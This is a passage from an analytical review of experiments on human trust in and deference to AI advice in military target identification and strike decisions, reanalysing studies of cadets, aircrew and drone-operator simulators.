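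Horowitz and Kahn's main hypothesis is that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much (automation bias), and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. To test this, they combined factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

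The shape fits the theory, but the curve measures how often people switched their answers, not how often they were wrong. The 25% at the peak could therefore include many cases where people sensibly followed good advice, and the 20% at the bottom does not necessarily reflect aversion to AI. The top of the curve also depends on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

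An analysis in the appendix is more informative because it counts only switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who are right about half the time and switch at random would score about 50%, so the better-informed respondents could tell good advice from bad to some extent. It isn't clear why knowing about AI would help people identify aircraft, and these respondents may simply have paid closer attention to the survey.

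### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to future US Army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

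The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. But the two groups reported almost the same trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians on a scale from 0 to 1), and a person's trust score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and these answers partly cancel out in the average score. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who did not by 27 percentage points, while among cadets the sceptics were ahead by 7 points. Beliefs about accuracy are more relevant to the task than general feelings about AI, so a questionnaire about a system's accuracy might predict reliance better than one about AI as a whole.

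Cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%). They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The civilians barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' pattern as a sign of calibrated trust.

That goes too far, because the cadets adjusted their reliance to a description of the adviser, and the correctness of the advice was random whichever description they read. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if test reports are honest and the tests resemble the battlefield, but it could mislead an officer who has only a manufacturer's assurance. Since the cadets treated the human analyst and the algorithm alike, their errors look like ordinary deference to a colleague's advice, with little that is specific to machines.

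These switching rates are about half those in the article's summary tables, which give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. The lower figures may count only switches towards the advice. If so, in about half of all changes respondents abandoned an answer the adviser had just agreed with, which would suggest carelessness or confusion.

### What the 9.0% and 3.9% count

Kahn and colleagues calculated automation bias from the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft's features against a guide. An AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice for the 702 civilians and about 520 for the 236 cadets. The article's totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to these, so they appear to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right. The 7% in the pathology experiment had the same flaw of counting cases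 with correct advice.

If half of the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies, the civilians faced wrong advice about 796 times and followed it 143 times (18%). The cadets faced it about 258 times and followed it 20 times (8%). The researchers' statistical model, restricted to rounds with wrong advice, gives nearly the same rates, 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

Even these rates include rounds in which the respondent had already made the same mistake as the AI. Practice scores give a rough idea of how often this happened. Civilians got 52% of the practice images right and cadets 77%.

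| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a correct first answer (estimate) | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

The over-reliance rates in the last row are only estimates, because the timed rounds were harder than practice. If first answers in those rounds were less accurate, the true rates would be higher. By these estimates, civilians who had identified an aircraft correctly gave up their answer about one time in three when the AI disagreed, and cadets did so about one time in ten. Both the civilians' over-reliance and the cadets' advantage are larger than the published percentages suggest.

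The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious fault, because they imply implausibly inaccurate first answers. According to the article, civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias in both groups. But 45.1% of the civilians' 1,592 trials is 718, or about 90% of the rounds in which the advice was correct. Civilians could have rejected correct advice that often only if their first answers were wrong in at least 90% of the rounds with correct advice, which is far worse than guessing. The cadets' 229 supposed rejections in about 258 such rounds would imply a similar error rate, although the cadets scored 77% in practice.

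The count must therefore include rounds in which the respondent's first answer and the advice were both correct and the respondent rightly kept that answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, but in many of these rounds the advice agreed with the respondent, so there was nothing to reject. The published data don't show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, or that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues had used that second claim as evidence that training reduces acceptance of bad advice without reducing rejection of good advice.

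### Skill, timing and training

The cadets wrongly deferred to the AI less often than the civilians did, but the comparison doesn't establish why. Military training is one possible explanation, and the most obvious alternative is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing because there were only two possible answers. Someone who can barely do the task has little reason to prefer their own answer to a tested algorithm's, so switching may be reasonable given what they know.

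The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which made no significant difference in their model. Skill could still be an explanation, because it may have two opposing effects. Skilled people answer correctly more often, so they have more correct answers that wrong advice could overturn, but they are also likely to hold on to those answers more firmly. These effects could cancel out across all rounds with wrong advice. A better test would include only rounds in which the first answer was right.

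Timing also complicates the comparison, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to students. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. Yet they also attribute part of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the tools that appeared between the two surveys. Those tools could also have changed how young civilians respond to AI advice.

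The civilians also came from nine countries, on average fewer than 80 from each, while all the cadets attended one American academy. About 57% of the civilians were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The statistical model adjusts for age and sex but not for nationality or motivation. Cadets who expect to use such systems in combat, and whose course director asked them to take part, may try harder than members of a survey panel.

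Across both groups, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, so this result doesn't support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. The statistical model assumed a straight-line relationship, though, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn proposed. The estimate for cadets is also based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

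Defense One described the study less carefully. Its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, describes an effect of training, but the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The article also refers to a mistaken chatbot, but the AI advice in the experiment was a sentence on a screen. In the same article, Horowitz more cautiously said that the study suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

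### A robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues made participants much less certain of what they had seen. In each of 12 trials, eight aerial images of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on the image meant enemy fighters and a tilde meant civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

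Participants classified the site and rated their confidence. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs, then gave its opinion, and they classified the site again. The robot commented once more before they decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. It processed no images, and it agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of the right answer.

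To encourage participants to take the decisions seriously, the researchers showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies who escaped would go on to harm civilians, so participants couldn't protect the innocent by never firing. In questionnaires afterwards, participants said they had taken the task seriously.

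In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their classification in 58.3% of cases, and its physical presence made no detectable difference. The second experiment tested three versions of the adviser with 423 US adults online. When the adviser disagreed, participants reversed 67.9% of their classifications with the animated humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that talked, and 65.1% with the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. The text box, the closest of the three to a military display, was nearly as persuasive as the humanoid.

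When the AI disagreed with their first classification, participants made the opposite decision about firing from the one that classification implied in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. They gave up "ally" less readily than "enemy", so they were harder to persuade to strike than to hold fire. This is somewhat reassuring for civilians on the ground, but the same reluctance to strike would make people more likely to accept wrong advice that a real launcher is harmless.

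The reversal rates don't capture how the robot affected people when it agreed with them. Its agreement raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments, even though it was no evidence that they were right. An officer who has misidentified a truck may be less likely to look again if a machine agrees. As the earlier example of 100 vehicles showed, errors that the human and the machine share can make up most of the errors that get through.

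### How reversals become errors

Random advice makes it possible to calculate how much a given amount of deference should reduce accuracy. Let A be the share of first answers that are correct, and r the share of answers that people reverse when the adviser disagrees. Suppose that people are equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right, so the share correct afterwards is A(1 − r) + (1 − A)r, or A − r(2A − 1).

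In the first experiment, A was 72.1% and r was 58.3%. Out of 100 disagreements, participants would start with about 72 right answers, lose 42 by reversing them and gain 16 by reversing wrong answers, which leaves 46. The table compares this prediction with the published results.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
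| Predicted accuracy after disagreement | 46.3% | 44.8% |
| Reported accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students did better than the formula predicts, so they must have reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. If their first answers were as accurate when the AI disagreed as they were overall, the published figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones in those cases. Their own memory of the images therefore still had some influence. The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Participants who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed.

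In the second experiment, the reported accuracy is lower than predicted. This would happen if participants gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The figures are consistent only if first answers were right in at least 75% of the trials in which the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. With about 2,500 such trials, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so one of the percentages may come from a different set of trials. The discrepancy is a few points and does not cast doubt on the high rate of reversal.

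The fall in accuracy results largely from that reversal rate, so it adds little further evidence. If people reverse half of their answers at random, the formula gives 50% however skilled they are. UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), reported that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices fell to about 50%. The 50% figure applies only when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants nearly always kept their answers and their accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy over all trials fell to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

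The same deference would have helped if the robot had been a good adviser. If it had been right 90% of the time and made its mistakes independently of the students', who were right 72% of the time, they would have disagreed in about a third of trials. The students' initial answers would have been right in only 22% of those trials, and reversing 58.3% of them would have raised their accuracy there to about 55%. Random advice shows how much deference reduces accuracy when the adviser is useless. The loss with a real system depends on how often it is wrong when the human is right.

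### Why the robot was so persuasive

The cadets' 3.9% and the students' 58.3% are shares of different totals. A like-for-like comparison uses the share of disagreements that ended in a switch. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, however accurate the respondent is. Applied to the counts in the West Point study, this means the civilians switched in roughly 28% of disagreements and the cadets in roughly 19%. These estimates assume an exactly even split between right and wrong advice, but they reduce the gap between cadets and students from fifteenfold to threefold.

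The civilians' 28% is also close to the rate in other fields. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people used AI advice for tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, which works out to about 29% of all disagreements. The participants in the drone simulation switched at least twice as often, even though their AI's advice was random and the AI in the civilian datasets was right 77% of the time.

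The vanished images probably explain much of the difference. Respondents in the easy aircraft rounds could compare visible features with a guide, but in the drone task the symbol disappeared before the robot spoke, and nothing on the screen could settle the disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues had piloted the drone task to make it hard but not impossible, and average confidence in the first answer was only about 55 out of 100. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, many of these reversals may not count as automation bias, because participants had no evidence they could have checked with reasonable effort.

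Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot was logical given these ratings, but they had overrated the robot, and the experiment gave them almost no way to correct that belief.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but that would have been difficult in 12 trials. The robot disagreed six times. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate robot about four times in 12. Someone who thought they were only slightly better than guessing, right perhaps 55% of the time, would have expected five or six disagreements with an excellent robot. The aircraft task did not reveal the adviser's record either, but respondents at least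 learned from its practice rounds how accurate they were themselves.

The use of students can't fully explain the results, because only the first experiment relied on them, and the online adults in the second, whose average age was 42, reversed their answers more often. Social pressure from a talking robot cannot be the main cause either, because advice from a text box also changed many answers. Neither sample had relevant expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted another person. The cadets' nearly equal response to analysts and algorithms is a reason to doubt that they did.

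Asking participants for a first answer may have lowered all of these rates. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality, where a coloured marker showed the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time if its answer appeared instantly and 61.1% if it appeared after a delay. Baker and colleagues argue that the delay let people form their own impression first. But the slower AI was also more accurate, so something other than the delay may explain the difference, and the sample was very small.

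Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military target detection, and they recommend repeating it with people who have relevant training. Their participants could not replay footage, ask a colleague or wait for another sensor, as a targeting officer often can. Officers also work with the same system for months and may learn where it fails, although in war they may never find out who was in a vehicle they targeted. The Israeli targeting study described in the next section comes closer to officers' working conditions.

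## Strike decisions by military personnel in realistic simulations

Several research teams have given soldiers, cadets and pilots simulated strike decisions that were more realistic than the aircraft and drone tasks. Depending on the study, participants used a replica of a targeting system, chose between conflicting reports within seconds or watched filmed encounters through a gunsight. They were often wary of AI or ignored it. This may not contradict the heavy deference in the drone experiment, because the two studies with the clearest signs of aversion tested whether people prefer a human source to an AI, and someone with that preference may still miss the AI's mistakes.

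### A replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then tested in two experiments how it affected combat decisions. Participants assessed intelligence from either the AI or human analysts about a target and decided whether to approve a strike.

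Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). This preference was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added information consisted of "explainable AI" features and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

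Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, although they have little evidence from targeting and overlook research in which people avoid machines when the risks are high. The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of that assumption, that soldiers find a recommendation more convincing because a computer produced it.

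These results are much weaker evidence that soldiers catch a computer's mistakes. Shereshevsky reports "no evidence of automation bias", but that statement rests on a comparison between AI and human sources. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the question as whether decision-makers will defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. Someone who approves fewer strikes when the intelligence comes from an AI is deferring less to the AI than to an analyst, but may be deferring heavily to both.

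### What an approval rate can hide

A hypothetical example shows the difference between caution and judgement. Suppose that of 100 recommended strikes, 80 are on real military targets and 20 are on civilians misidentified as fighters. Suppose also that the mix is the same whether an analyst or an AI recommended them.

| Source and behaviour | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Mistaken strikes approved (of 20) | Overall approval |
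|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| AI, officers are more cautious about everything | 48 | 12 | 60% |
| AI, officers check and find most mistakes | 58 | 2 | 60% |
| AI with explanations, officers are reassured | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| AI with explanations, officers judge better | 78 | 2 | 80% |

Approval of AI-sourced strikes is 20 points lower in both the second and third rows, so a researcher who saw only the approval rates would report the same aversion in both. But the cautious officers approved 12 mistaken strikes, while the careful officers approved two. General caution spares some civilians because fewer strikes go ahead, but one in five of the remaining strikes is still mistaken, the same share as in the first row.

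The result about explanations has the same problem. In the last two rows, explanations completely close the gap with the human analyst. They may have only reassured officers, or they may have helped officers recognise sound targets. The gap could also close because detailed information makes people more critical of the human analyst's strikes. To find out whether explanations improved judgement, researchers would have to compare approval of sound and mistaken recommendations, with and without explanations.

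The gap may have closed for a simpler reason. Participants who know little about a target have to judge a report partly by who wrote it. When they have more facts, they can judge those instead, and the source matters less. Relying on the facts would be an improvement if they were independent of the AI's conclusion. But if the AI selected them, an officer could examine them carefully and still see only the evidence in favour of a strike.

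Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In the experiment on AI explanations described earlier, participants did not correct wrong advice more often when they saw explanations. A study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, but engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. The AI recommended settings for a user interface, so the result may not apply to recommendations about targets. Still, it suggests that accuracy can improve even when people are not enthusiastic about the AI, which approval rates alone would not show.

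The larger gap at high collateral damage could mean that participants distrust AI more when civilians are at risk. It could also mean that they distrust it by the same small amount in every case, but that this changes their decision only when the case is close. For example, an officer might give a target a military value of 10 and multiply it by the chance that the identification is right. If the officer puts that chance at 90% for an analyst and 80% for the AI, the strike is worth 9 on the analyst's identification and 8 on the AI's. The officer would approve both strikes if the expected civilian harm counted as 2, but only the analyst's if it counted as 8.5. Any weighing of harm against advantage could produce the same pattern, although the legal test of proportionality is not a sum like this.

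"Aversion" may be an unfair word for trusting a human intelligence officer more than an AI. The officer may be more reliable, because they may know about a source's motives or a recent raid and can answer other officers' questions. Participants could reasonably assume this, unless the experiment had given them grounds to think the officer and the AI were equally reliable.

A replica interface reproduces what an officer sees, but not necessarily the working conditions. The project page calls the research an "experimental survey", and survey participants don't have a commander waiting for more targets. According to War on the Rocks, press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, describe operators who spent little time on each proposed strike. Those reports and the experiments could both be accurate, because people who are sceptical of an AI when they have time to think may approve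 its recommendations quickly under pressure. Even a sizeable preference for human intelligence is compatible with approving most of what the AI proposes. Shereshevsky calls the research a single study with clear limitations and wants future work to identify when people rely on AI more or less.

### French aircrew with two conflicting reports

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, the French researchers Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) had pilots choose between information from a human and from an AI. The experiment simulated close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. The pilots read a description of an enemy target and saw two satellite images of different places, both matching the description. One image came from a controller, a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets, and the other from an autonomous drone equipped with AI. The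 screen showed each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the pilots had five seconds to choose an image.

The researchers compared 37 student pilots, aged 20 to 28, with 37 operational pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46, who had flown such missions. All were men, and each made 64 choices. The table shows how often they chose the human controller's image.

| Stated reliability | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
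|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

The aircrew and the students usually chose the more reliable source, whether it was the human controller or the AI. But the aircrew chose a less reliable controller in 28% of cases and a less reliable AI in 11%, while students did so in 37% and 24%. Choosing the less reliable human is a form of algorithm aversion, and choosing the less reliable AI resembles automation bias. Both groups made both errors, but algorithm aversion was more common.

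Marchand and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias, because neither group preferred the AI overall. But this is an average, and the students still sided with the less reliable AI almost a quarter of the time, which would be a serious problem if the reliability figures were accurate. Some of these choices probably did not reflect trust, since participants may have picked whichever image looked more like the description.

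If the AI is right 90% of the time and the controller 70%, and their errors are independent, the chance that only the AI is right about a target is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the chance that only the controller is right is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. When only one of them is right, the AI's image is therefore the right one about four times out of five, so a pilot who favours the controller, the less reliable source, will usually attack the wrong place.

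The participants also seem to have demanded a larger lead in reliability from the AI than from the human controller. When the controller was more reliable, the size of the lead made no difference to how often they chose the controller. When the AI was more reliable, they chose it significantly more often if its lead was at least 30 percentage points than if it was 20.

Marchand and colleagues expected older and more experienced aircrew to prefer the AI. They found the opposite, and suggest that squadron training and real missions may have made the aircrew's behaviour more uniform. But the difference between the groups is less certain than the abstract implies. When the sources were equally reliable, neither the gap between 71% and 60% nor the students' preference for the controller was statistically significant. The aircrew's preference for the controller is the firm result. The aircrew were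 older than the students, had worked with controllers and knew what a mistake near friendly troops could mean, and the experiment cannot separate these influences.

The five-second limit did not push participants towards the AI, at least when a human's answer was available just as quickly, although researchers often expect time pressure to have that effect. In a real operation, the AI may answer within seconds while the controller is still looking for the target, and a pilot who prefers the controller may have to act without the controller's answer.

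The experiment did not measure willingness to strike. Participants had to choose an image even when both sources were only 20% reliable and a careful pilot would attack neither place. The researchers also made the images equally plausible, so the experiment could not test whether pilots would recognise a wrong target.

### Australian cadets and labels on a gunsight

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and other Australian researchers asked 81 cadets to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 filmed encounters of about 20 seconds each and could either shoot, by moving a crosshair and clicking, or hold fire. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

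In one series of clips, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached a colleague. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of Athena AI, software that draws a box around an object on the screen and names it. Other clips had no labels. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the orders and the law of war, so cadets were supposed to spare anyone holding only a camera or a phone.

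Labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues infer that the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will take its output into account, but these cadets may not have.

The published model can also be used to estimate how well the cadets performed, which the article does not discuss. The model gives the log-odds of a correct decision, which convert to the following percentages, averaged over the other features of the clips.

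| Clip | Correct when the stranger was armed | Correct when the stranger was unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the cabin, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| Leaving the cabin, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Walking past, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Walking past, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

If the model is right, cadets shot a stranger with a camera in about 70% of the sharper cabin clips and 86% of the blurrier ones. Dobos and colleagues describe the correct choice in their scenarios as fairly obvious. That description fits the second series but not the cabin clips. The cadets may have mistaken the camera for a weapon, or treated a stranger's approach in hostile territory as a threat in itself.

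In the second series, the cadets were already right so often that correct labels could improve their decisions only slightly. In the cabin clips they were wrong far more often, but correct labels still barely helped. For a stranger with a camera at higher resolution, the model implies correct decisions in 29% of cases with a correct label, 27% with an incorrect one and 32% with none. This matters for oversight because correct labels, which could have stopped the cadets from shooting an unarmed person, influenced them as little as wrong ones did.

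The study is too small to show that labels have no effect. Its 972 decisions are split among four statistical models, one for each combination of clip type and resolution. A rough calculation from the standard errors for the sharper cabin clips suggests that, compared with an incorrect label, a correct one could have done anything from nearly halving the odds of a correct decision to more than doubling them. For the sharper clips in the second series, the best estimate is that correct labels doubled the odds, but it is even less precise.

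The cadets also had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and half the labels in the full set of clips were incorrect, so they deserved little weight. The warning cannot fully explain the cadets' behavior, though, because Holbrook and colleagues' robot also introduced itself as fallible and most participants still gave in when it disagreed. Another reason is that the labels identified objects, while the orders were about intent. The briefing mentioned that local civilians carried weapons, so even a perfectly reliable "rifle" label would not have been enough for a cadet to decide whether to fire.

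### Longer experience with advisers and weapons

In all the experiments so far, participants used an unfamiliar AI for a single session, whereas officers may use the same system for months. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Merritt and others in which people at first favoured an automated adviser over a human one, then moved towards the human as they interacted with both. A single session can therefore measure people's trust while it is still changing.

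In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-and-control simulation. A humanoid robot helped 41 of them with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets, and a human helped the other 21. The cadets then considered a hypothetical war and chose among five options, ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. The options that saved more soldiers also led to fewer deaths overall.

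The cadets' assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After this, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48%) changed their answer. The assistant then recommended protecting the civilians, which meant that more soldiers would die. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended with their original answer.

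The nearly equal rates suggest that months of work with a robot can make it about as persuasive as a person. With such small groups, however, the true rates could differ by some 25 percentage points in either direction. No cadets answered the question again without advice, so some may have changed their minds simply by reconsidering. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, a change of mind is evidence of influence but not of automation bias. The cadets' view of acceptable civilian deaths moved easily with the latest recommendation, which should worry commanders. But conflicting advice made many of them return to their first answer, so Tossell and colleagues recommend that an AI adviser show competing values together.

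US Army researchers have come closest to testing trust in actual weapons. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop war game, a virtual battlefield, mock battles and live firing. The soldiers worked with or observed lethal drones, armed four-legged robots and AI planning software. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in a lethal drone before and after training and again after two rounds of missions. These repeated ratings could show how trust changes when soldiers see a weapon succeed or fail.

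The live-fire event could also capture failures that a laboratory would have to simulate. Researchers assigned soldiers to three groups, which used the drone with varying success, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice. But the article describes the research programme and gives no trust scores, so readers cannot tell how much trust the soldiers lost or whether anything restored it.

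Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own trust questionnaire because existing ones mostly come from civilians. It included questions about whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. When the researchers analysed which answers went together, they found four separate factors. Three concerned whether the weapon followed the mission plan, its dangers, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what they expected. They concluded that the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, and they partly blamed confusing questions. A soldier may believe both that a drone will follow its plan and that it is a danger to the platoon, and a single trust score would not separate these beliefs.

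### Why people resist AI in one simulation and follow it in another

Experiments appear to conflict over whether people are averse to AI or defer to it, largely because they compare the AI with different alternatives. Some compare it with another person's report, and others with the participant's own judgement.

| Study | Participants | Alternative to the AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Human intelligence officers | Fewer approvals for the AI until participants saw more detail |
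| Marchand and colleagues | French aircrew and student pilots | A human controller | At equal reliability, 71% of aircrew choices and 60% of student choices favoured the human |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian cadets | Their own view of a video | No detectable effect of labels |
| West Point aircraft task | US cadets | Their own view of a partly hidden aircraft | Switched in roughly 19% of disagreements |
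| Holbrook and colleagues | US students and online adults | Their memory of a vanished image | Reversed 58% to 67% of answers after disagreement |
| Tossell and colleagues | US cadets | Their own moral judgement | 48% changed their answer after advice |

The same person could show the first two results and still defer heavily to an AI. An officer might prefer an analyst to an AI but trust either one over their own impression of a blurred image. If no analyst is available, that preference does not protect against the AI's errors.

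In the three identification tasks where the AI's advice competed with people's own judgement, people deferred more when they had less to look at. This fits the earlier explanation that Holbrook's robot was persuasive because the images had vanished. But the studies also differ in their participants and in the form of the advice. The Australian cabin clips complicate the comparison, because the cadets seem to have trusted what they saw even when it misled them. People may defer less when they feel able to judge a case, whether or not they judge it well.

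The kind of output probably matters too. The Australian labels identified objects, while Holbrook's robot told participants that their answer was wrong. This fits the earlier finding that people over-rely more on aids that recommend an action than on aids that support analysis. An officer might ignore a box marking a truck on a video feed but accept the same classification when the system uses it to recommend a strike.

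Military experience is a less convincing explanation. Personnel in the Israeli and French studies were wary of AI, but half of the US cadets followed a robot's advice about civilian deaths. The French aircrew were more inclined than students to choose the human, but also more consistent in choosing the AI when it was more reliable. Experience may therefore teach people both to prefer colleagues and to use information about reliability. Whether experience protects civilians would depend on how good that information is.

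High stakes do not reliably make people averse to automation either. Marchand and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied less on automation as risk increased, but also one by Lyons and Stokes in which participants at an air base chose an automated aid more often. Participants in all these simulations knew that nobody would die. Among the three identification tasks, participants deferred most in Holbrook's, even though it included photographs of civilians.

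Workload could matter more than any of these differences, but none of these experiments tested a long queue of strikes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets but only 45% of the AI's, they would show extreme aversion to the AI by any of the measures above. They would still approve more than 8,000 AI-generated strikes a year, compared with 90 from the analysts, and have far less time to check each one.

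## Simulator studies of machines that recommend, wait for a veto or act alone

In the strike simulations so far, the AI only supplied information or advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have also varied the machine's authority. In their simulators, the software waits for an operator's approval, acts unless the operator stops it, or acts alone. The researchers can count late reactions and wrong strikes.

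Many of these studies predate modern AI. The automation usually followed a script or fixed rules, and the experimenters often decided when it would fail. That limits how far the results apply to current AI, but it lets researchers test people on the same kinds of failure when the machine recommends, waits for a veto or acts alone.

### Four armed drones and one operator

Researchers call the human-in-the-loop arrangement "management by consent". They call the human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the operator can only veto the machine's actions, "management by exception".

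*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared both kinds of arrangement in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One person supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to steer them around threats, answer commanders' questions and revise the plan when orders changed. Orders changed seven times in a quiet session and 13 times in a busy one.

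In three versions of the software, the operator had to order each drone to arm and then to fire. These versions differed only in how they helped with the schedule. One showed it as a table, another as a coloured timeline, and the third added warnings of busy periods and suggested which strikes to delay. In the fourth version, the computer armed and fired by itself when a drone was at its target at the scheduled time, and the operator could veto either step.

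Suppose that during a trial, a drone is circling a target that commanders have just taken off the list, and the operator has missed the message while rerouting another drone.

1. **The drone is ready to arm.** Under consent, it sends a status message and waits. Under veto, a yellow box with a countdown of up to 30 seconds appears beside its timeline.
2. **The operator is still busy.** Under consent, the drone stays unarmed. Under veto, the countdown ends and it arms.
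3. **The time to fire arrives.** Under consent, the firing window closes without a shot, and the drone goes on circling until the operator sends it elsewhere. Under veto, a red box counts down to the shot, and the drone fires unless the operator notices.

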